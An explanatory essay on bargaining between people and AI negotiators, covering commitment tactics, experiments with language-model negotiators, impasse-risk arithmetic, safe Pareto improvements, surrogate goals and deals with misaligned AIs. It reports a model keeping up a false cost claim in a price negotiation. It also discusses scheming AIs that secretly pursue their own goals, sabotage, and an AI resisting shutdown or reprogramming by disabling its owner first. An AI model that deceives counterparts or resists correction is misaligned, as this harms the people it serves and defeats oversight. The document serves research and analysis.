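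Having many copies may help an AI agent hold firm. If thousands of copies respond to a situation in the same way, then when one concedes, they all do. Each copy therefore has the same reason to refuse as Schelling's insurance company, which has to consider many later claims. Similarity can also help agents on opposite sides cooperate. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) studies agents that decide whether to cooperate based on how similar they are. If a shopper's agent and a company's agent ran on the same model, this might help them reach a deal, though not necessarily a good one for the shopper.

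But people can rehearse against a copy of an AI agent before the real talks. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, presented OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with every possible offer from 0 to 100 points, a hundred times each, and recorded its responses. No human negotiator would agree to that much testing. Someone who has tested a model this way doesn't have to believe its claims about its limits, as long as the copy in the real talks has the same instructions.

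Commitments by a company's AI agent may not last long. Forlini reports that OpenAI began distributing Dots' tasks among different models in November 2026 and released two new models within weeks. An agent that is stubborn because of how one model was trained may stop being stubborn when the company replaces that model. A limit in the surrounding code could survive the change, but the company can edit that code too.

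An AI system that controlled its own code would have no owner to release it from a commitment, but it could presumably remove any commitment it had added, unless it gave up that ability or placed the commitment somewhere it couldn't reach. A legislature's slowness is a disadvantage in a race to commit first, but it also makes laws harder to repeal, so a legislature may be able to bind itself more firmly than such a system.

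### How people respond to machines

People may not need a commitment device if they are too proud or angry to accept a machine's terms. In *For What It's Worth*, Erlei, Das and colleagues (2022) ran an ultimatum game with 480 participants. Responders could choose among three kinds of opponent: a person, a person with an AI adviser, or an AI system that acted for a passive human proposer. They usually preferred a human opponent and wanted more money to reach a deal with the AI system. Even those who expected the AI system to maximise its income mostly avoided it, against their own financial interest.

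Other experiments found less resistance. *Ultimatum bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues, 2024) reports that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike. Fu and colleagues had 78 people in Osaka divide 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4, in up to three rounds. Each round of delay cut the value of the more patient side's share by 40% and the other side's by 60%. The more patient side always made the first offer.

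If both sides had cared only about points, the patient side would have offered 16 and kept 84. GPT-5.4, the patient side, instead offered 40 in 253 of the 260 games in which it went first. People accepted 86% of its offers of less than half, compared with 85% of such offers from other people. They accepted 98% when the AI agent's points could go towards another participant's payment. Fu and colleagues attribute this higher rate to concern for the other person, although participants had to work out from the payment rules that someone else could benefit.

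Erlei and colleagues may have found a different result because their responders could choose a different opponent. People might make an effort to avoid bargaining with a machine, yet accept its offer when they have nobody else to bargain with. If so, pride protects a shopper who can go elsewhere more than a government facing a single AI system.

People who bargain through a machine may earn less if their opponents are human. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026) had 2,234 people divide 12 points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal without the third. Each player saw the others labelled as human or AI, though all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less. Less than a third of the difference came from others leaving them out of deals, and the rest from worse terms when they were included.

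The gap was almost as large when the instructions described the AI players as delegates acting for a person. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024) describes an experiment in which participants could let an AI make their decisions in several games. Fu and colleagues cite a finding by Dvorak and others that proposers offer less when a language model decides for the responder. Guilt may partly explain this. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch found in 2016 that people feel less guilt when they make an unfair offer to an AI agent than to a person. An AI rival would not necessarily treat a software delegate worse than a person, so using a delegate may be less of a disadvantage against another AI.

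### Whether AI negotiators give in to a final offer

A binding demand is useful only if the rival prefers a small share to nothing. In some tests, AI negotiators show this preference more consistently than people. Erdogan and colleagues had pairs of identical models bargain over the price of an item. In the shortest version, one model made a single offer and the other could only accept or refuse. They told the models to maximise their own gains, and in one condition both models knew what the item was worth to each side.

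When two copies of GPT-5.1 played under these rules, sellers got 97.3% of the surplus in the deals they reached when they made the offer and 0.4% when they received it. Human responders often refuse offers far better than 0.4%. A person with a truly final offer might therefore get nearly everything from such a model, but a model making the final offer to a person would probably have to be more generous.

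With six messages instead of two, most of the models divided the surplus more evenly, but Grok 4.7 did not. Its sellers got 98.7% when they made the first offer and 17.4% when the buyer did. GPT-5.1 tended to raise its demands near the end. It asked for more than in its previous proposal in 13 of the 17 negotiations where it made the last possible offer.

But AI negotiators don't always give in. In one of the negotiations that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce, a GPT-5.1 buyer made a final offer of 26 and said it would otherwise walk away. The seller, Claude Sonnet 5, had a cost of 22.4 but had been claiming a higher one. It repeated the claim and refused the offer, giving up a gain of 3.6. Neither model knew the other's limit, and GPT-5.1's notes show it had believed the false claim.

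GPT-5.4 also refused 41 of the 260 opening offers people made to it in the Osaka experiment. Unlike the models facing a single final offer, it could make a counteroffer, and in 40 of the 41 cases it proposed terms that were worth less to it after the delay than the offer it had refused.

Firmness also varies between models. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), buyers and sellers negotiated a sale in which any price from $225,000 to $235,000 was acceptable to both. People scored between 0.60 and 0.65 on an index of how rigidly they held to their prices. GPT-4.1-mini, which tended to give in early, scored 0.04, while GPT-4o-mini scored 0.71 as a seller. These are old models, and newer ones may behave differently.

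The strongest evidence of refusal comes from Payne's simulated nuclear crises, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 games. No model ever chose to accommodate the other side or withdraw, even under acute pressure, and threats led to escalation more often than to compliance. The models were playing national leaders with a great deal to lose by backing down, so they might behave differently when negotiating a price. The games also suggest that an AI negotiator's past behaviour can be a poor predictor of its response to an ultimatum, since GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but three-quarters of those with one.

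## Whether people should bargain this way with AI agents

Even people who could bind themselves against a patient AI agent might be wise not to. The argument that they should needs four premises:

1. Without a commitment, the AI agent would take most of the surplus.
2. It would believe the commitment.
3. People could tolerate an impasse.
4. They have no cheaper remedy.

How well these commitments hold depends on the stakes. A shopper who can't agree on a price for a camera can buy a different one. But if a government depends on an AI system to run its power grid, an impasse could cause blackouts.

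### Whether the AI agent would take most of the surplus

In ordinary commerce, competition limits what a company's software can charge, however long it can wait. Current models also demand less than Rubinstein's game predicts. In the Osaka experiment, for example, GPT-5.4 offered 40 points out of 100. But a company has good reason to replace a generous negotiator with one that earns more. Competition also doesn't protect customers who can't switch suppliers, such as a business whose records are all in one supplier's format.

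In high-stakes dealings, the AI system may be the less patient side. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals but are too weak to take power. Such a system should expect a more capable successor to replace it, perhaps within months. Its developers can wait, so they may not need a commitment tactic. An AI system is more plausibly the patient side if it controls its own hardware and doesn't expect to be replaced.

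### Whether it would believe the commitment

A shopper can rarely commit herself for long enough to matter, while a law or a standing purchasing rule may last for years. But the worse an impasse would be, the less believable it is that people would go through with one. If a city vowed to go without electricity for a year rather than pay more than its limit, the seller would expect it to give in within days. The city could make the vow believable by giving up its power to back down, but a mistake would then be disastrous.

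An AI system may also doubt what people tell it. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* points out that AI systems are very vulnerable when they try to work out what is true, because people have so much control over them. A system that reads about a new law binding the government's negotiators might suspect that the law is part of a test.

### How much risk of impasse is worth accepting

Suppose the impatient side can bargain freely and get 1/11 of the surplus, or commit itself to demanding half. Write p for the chance that the commitment ends in impasse, and c for whatever an impasse costs beyond the lost surplus. Committing is worthwhile if

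(1 − p) × 1/2 − p × c ≥ 1/11

so that

p ≤ (9/22)/(1/2 + c)

If the impatient side loses only the surplus in an impasse, it can accept up to an 82% chance of one. If it loses a further 1, equal to the whole surplus, the limit falls to 27%. The limit would be 29% if an impasse left the impatient side exactly 1 worse off than free bargaining would. The table also shows the limits for someone who could get 40% without a commitment, as people did from GPT-5.4.

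| Further cost of an impasse | Largest acceptable chance if free bargaining brings 1/11 | Largest acceptable chance if free bargaining brings 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 7% |
| 10 | 4% | 1% |
| 100 | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Most shoppers are near the top of the table, so a firm limit can be a reasonable gamble for them. But a shopper who would get 40% without one shouldn't accept more than a one-in-five chance of losing the deal.

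A government facing a catastrophe could accept only a very small chance of impasse, and it would need to know that chance to within a fraction of a percentage point. Nobody can estimate it that precisely. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, no model chose to accommodate its rival, which suggests that the chance could be far too high. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that even arbitrarily capable agents could make incompatible demands, because they may start from different assumptions about each other.

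Defenders of firm commitment can reply that free bargaining can also end in an impasse. Suppose the chance of that is 1%, and an impasse brings a further loss of 100. The impatient side can then accept up to a 1.4% chance of impasse when it commits, so the decision depends on how much risk commitment adds.

They can also argue that people who give in will face the same demand again. Suppose an impasse would cost a further 10 and end all ten negotiations. If one successful stand also secured half of the surplus in the next nine, the acceptable chance of an impasse would rise from 4% to 27%. This is probably the best argument for taking a stand early, but it assumes that the AI agent would learn to expect firmness. The agent might instead learn to commit first.

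### What people give up by binding themselves

People who bind themselves early may ask for the wrong amount, but finding out the facts first takes time.

Suppose the patient side has an outside option worth 0.2 of the surplus with probability three in four, and 0.6 otherwise. The impatient side wants to commit but won't ask for more than half. If it commits today, its best demand is 0.4, which the patient side will accept in either case. If it waits a week to learn what the option is worth, it can ask for half three times out of four and for 0.4 otherwise, an average of 0.475. The week's delay reduces the value of that average to about 0.43, which is still better than 0.4. A two-week wait would reduce it to less than 0.39, so the impatient side would do better to commit at once.

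People negotiating with a new kind of AI system may have much more to learn than the value of one outside option. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, worries that people or early AI systems will hastily make crude commitments that rule out safer arrangements later.

Preparing a commitment also gives the rival a reason to commit first. If a patient AI agent sees a parliament debating a law that would require holding out for half of the surplus, the agent can avoid losing 0.41 of the surplus by committing to demand 10/11 before the vote.

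An impasse may also end later dealings. Suppose people lost 100 future agreements, each with a surplus similar to the current one, and would have received 1/11 of the surplus from each. They would lose a further amount equal to about 9 times the current surplus, and could accept only a 4% chance of impasse.

The effect on trust is less clear. A government that abandons a "final" demand gives AI systems a reason to doubt its promises as well as its threats. Keeping to the demand shows that the government does what it says, but it may also make others think they should avoid the government or act against it first.

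### Making delay cheaper

The safest remedy for impatience is to make waiting easier, as a union does with a strike fund. If the impatient side lowers its discount rate from 10% to 5% a week, its share of the surplus under Rubinstein's formula rises from 1/11 to 1/6, with no added risk of impasse.

A business can also start negotiating long before it needs the deal. A shopper can leave the haggling to software, since agents like those in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) could wait for weeks without taking up anyone's time. For most purchases, being able to wait or buy elsewhere probably makes binding demands unnecessary.

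Building up reserves helps less against a rival that loses almost nothing by waiting, and reserves can't prevent some of the losses that delay causes. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, imagine an AI system that offers a cure for a deadly cancer in exchange for computing power. Patients would die every week the talks continued, and no government reserves could prevent those deaths.

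### Making an impasse less harmful

If people can't avoid the risk of a clash, they may be able to agree beforehand to make one less damaging. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way two sides bargain that leaves neither worse off, however they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* with a story about two countries that both want an oil-rich desert.

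Each country's parliament appoints a representative, who can demand the desert or refrain. If both demand it, their armies fight. The table shows what each country gets, with the first country's payoff listed first.

| | Second country demands | Second country refrains |
|---|---|---|
| First country demands | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| First country refrains | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The countries could also leave their armies at home. If both did so and both demanded the desert, there would be no war and each would get 1. The other payoffs would stay the same. But a country that brings its army can invade one that doesn't, gaining 5 while the other loses 5, so both normally bring their armies.

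The parliaments can avoid war without agreeing on who should get the desert:

1. Each tells its representative to leave the army at home, on condition that the other parliament gives the same instruction.
2. Each also arranges its representative's pay so that a clash of demands is as bad for the representative as war would have been, a loss of 3.
3. The representatives now face exactly the choices and rewards in the table, so they should demand or refrain just as they would have done before.
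4. If both demand the desert, the representatives lose 3 each, but the countries get 1 each.

Suppose each representative would demand the desert a quarter of the time, which is the equilibrium in which both behave alike. War would break out one time in 16, and each country would get 0.75 on average. With the new instructions, each gets 1. The parliaments don't need to know these odds, because the change can't hurt either of them in any case.

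People and an AI system could each appoint a software delegate to bargain for them. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two sides who agree to honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. The delegates must treat the simulated loss as real, because a delegate that knew nothing bad would happen might demand more, and the other side would then have been safer without the agreement.

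Safe Pareto improvements don't change bargaining power. If the impatient side's delegate would have accepted a 1/11 share, it will still accept 1/11. So these improvements don't replace commitment as a way to get a larger share, but they could make commitment much less dangerous.

Making clashes harmless may tempt both sides to start with larger demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares this to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. It proposes that each side take part only if the other's demands are the same as they would have been otherwise. This could be hard to check, since it requires knowing what the other side would have demanded in a negotiation that never took place.

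The two sides must also agree on which improvement to use. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) tested several kinds of improvement on many randomly generated games. Improvements were available much more often when players could pay each other, but choosing between them also tended to be harder, because players can use payments to shift the gains from one to the other.

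Another proposal is to sell the losses from a clash to an outsider. In one version of the game of Chicken, two drivers lose 9 each if both dare, and every other outcome brings them a combined 6. They agree to play a harmless version instead, and if both "dare" in it, they pay an investor the 24 they saved, leaving each with −9 as before. Since their incentives haven't changed, they should play the same way. If each dares one time in six, the investor's claim is worth 24/36, or 2/3, which the drivers can collect in advance and share. This works only when money can substitute for the loss, so it would be little use to a government that fears a catastrophe.

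A mediator can also help two sides avoid an impasse. *Improving Social Welfare While Preserving Autonomy via a Pareto Mediator* (2021) describes a mediator program. Each party tells it what they would do alone and whether they want to delegate their decision. The program then looks for the outcome with the highest total payoff for those who delegate, as long as none of them gets less than if nobody had delegated. If two sides were about to agree on 10/11 and 1/11, the program would change nothing, because any gain for one would be a loss for the other.

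### Commitments with a fallback

A bargainer can build a similar protection into the commitment itself. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies this with programs that read each other's code.

In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their users. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, and the second reverses these values. A third slot is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both users get nothing. Each assistant may insist on its own user's favourite because it expects the other to yield.

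DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program keep its demand but add a fallback clause. If both programs have the clause and their demands clash, they switch to the fallback, here the third slot. Each user then gets 1, the same as if their assistant had yielded.

More generally, they show that players should be willing to renegotiate at least until each gets the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient agreement. An agreement is efficient if neither side can do better without hurting the other. The result assumes that players don't expect rivals to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. A rival that bargains harder against anyone with a fallback would break this assumption.

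If two sides can divide a surplus in any proportion, a side may get nothing from an efficient agreement. The fallback then prevents only losses beyond that, but these are the main danger in high-stakes dealings. If an impasse would otherwise leave the impatient side 10 worse off than getting nothing, a reliable fallback would raise the acceptable chance of a clash from 4% to 82%.

A more generous fallback could weaken the commitment. Suppose the impatient side has committed to demanding half and the patient side to demanding 10/11, and the fallback gives each side what the other's demand leaves. The impatient side then gets 1/11, the patient side gets 1/2, and the remaining 0.41 is wasted. The patient side gets half whether or not it gives way, so it has no reason to. To give it one, the impatient side would have to make the fallback slightly worse for its rival, perhaps 0.49. The Center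 on Long-Term Risk accepts that one of DiGiovanni and colleagues' programs has a related flaw, because it offers its fallback unconditionally, which invites exploitation.

A law or purchasing rule could set out a fallback, so nobody would need to read code, as long as the rival could check it and offer a matching one. For high-stakes dealings, such a fallback seems much better than a bare refusal to accept less than half. Each side would still have to trust the other to honour the fallback after a clash.

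### Surrogate goals

An AI agent might also threaten to do harm unless people give in. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* suggests giving the target an extra goal that doesn't otherwise matter, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. If the target cares about this as much as about survival, a rival can threaten to make the sphere instead of to kill. The target may still give in, but if it refuses, the rival carries out a harmless threat.

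People can't easily change what they care about, but they can instruct a software delegate to act as if it cared about something else. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried this with language models in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. In one example, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless it leaves a local market. The delegate should respond to a threat to burn the $100 just as it would to the advertising threat.

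They wrote 101 scenarios with matching threats of both kinds. Simply explaining the idea to a model worked badly. A three-step method worked much better:

1. One prompt asks the model whether the message contains a threat to burn money.
2. If it does, another prompt asks the model to rewrite it as an ordinary threat.
3. A third prompt, with no mention of surrogate goals, asks the model how to respond.

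The three-step method and training the models on suitable examples matched the responses about equally well, but the three-step method had fewer side effects. In situations without threats, the models' likelihood of preventing money from being burned changed by only 1% to 5% with the three-step method and by about 9% with training. The models included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old, and they could only give in or refuse. A real delegate might instead call the police or start its own advertising campaign, and it is unclear what the matching response to burned money would be.

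Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should make threats neither more nor less attractive. A firm commitment never to give in makes threats less attractive, so rivals might punish people who make one, and would aim the punishment at something those people really care about. But Baumann doesn't reject such commitments, and suggests that adopting a surrogate goal first could deflect the punishment.

In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann adds that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each kind of threat is. If the rival found burning money harder than buying advertisements, it might go back to the original threat. Even a perfect surrogate goal protects people from the threatened harm but doesn't get them a larger share.

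### Promises instead of demands

All these remedies take the conflict for granted, but people could also try to make cooperation more valuable to AI systems. Salib and Goldstein argue that under current law, people and a human-level AI system with different goals would be in a prisoner's dilemma. The system's owner would want to shut it down or reprogram it, and the system would want to prevent this, so each would do best to disable the other first.

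Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They prefer this to a peace treaty because nobody would be left to sue after a serious breach of the treaty. Courts could enforce small trades, and each side would lose the profits from future trades if it attacked the other. An AI system with property and contracts would also have more to lose from an impasse. They admit that these rights wouldn't solve everything, and the approach depends on people still having something worth buying.

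Other proposals would work without new legal rights. Redwood Research suggests that a company could offer an AI system money to stop sabotage or to reveal that it is misaligned, meaning that its goals conflict with those of its developers. The company would donate the money to a foundation whose trustees represent the system's interests. Most of it would probably stay in escrow until people could check whether the system had kept the deal. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes similar deals for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, with payment later.

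Here the AI system's patience helps people who can't safely pay in advance, because a patient system values a delayed payment more than an impatient one does. A payment due in two years is worth about 90% of its face value to a system that discounts at 0.1% a week, 35% to one that discounts at 1%, and almost nothing to one that discounts at 10%.

The system would also have to believe that it will be paid. Redwood Research considers this the main obstacle. A system might refuse to negotiate at all, because revealing its abilities or aims could weaken its position. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) is meant to help models trust a company's honest offers.

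*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more optimistic about credibility but describes other obstacles. A single company has no authority to promise an AI system a share of humanity's future resources, and people can't quickly check whether an AI system will keep a promise not to seize power. The paper therefore recommends considering deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, such as paying an AI system for evidence that it is misaligned. These deals would be too small to settle a high-stakes conflict, but they would give AI systems some experience of people keeping their promises.
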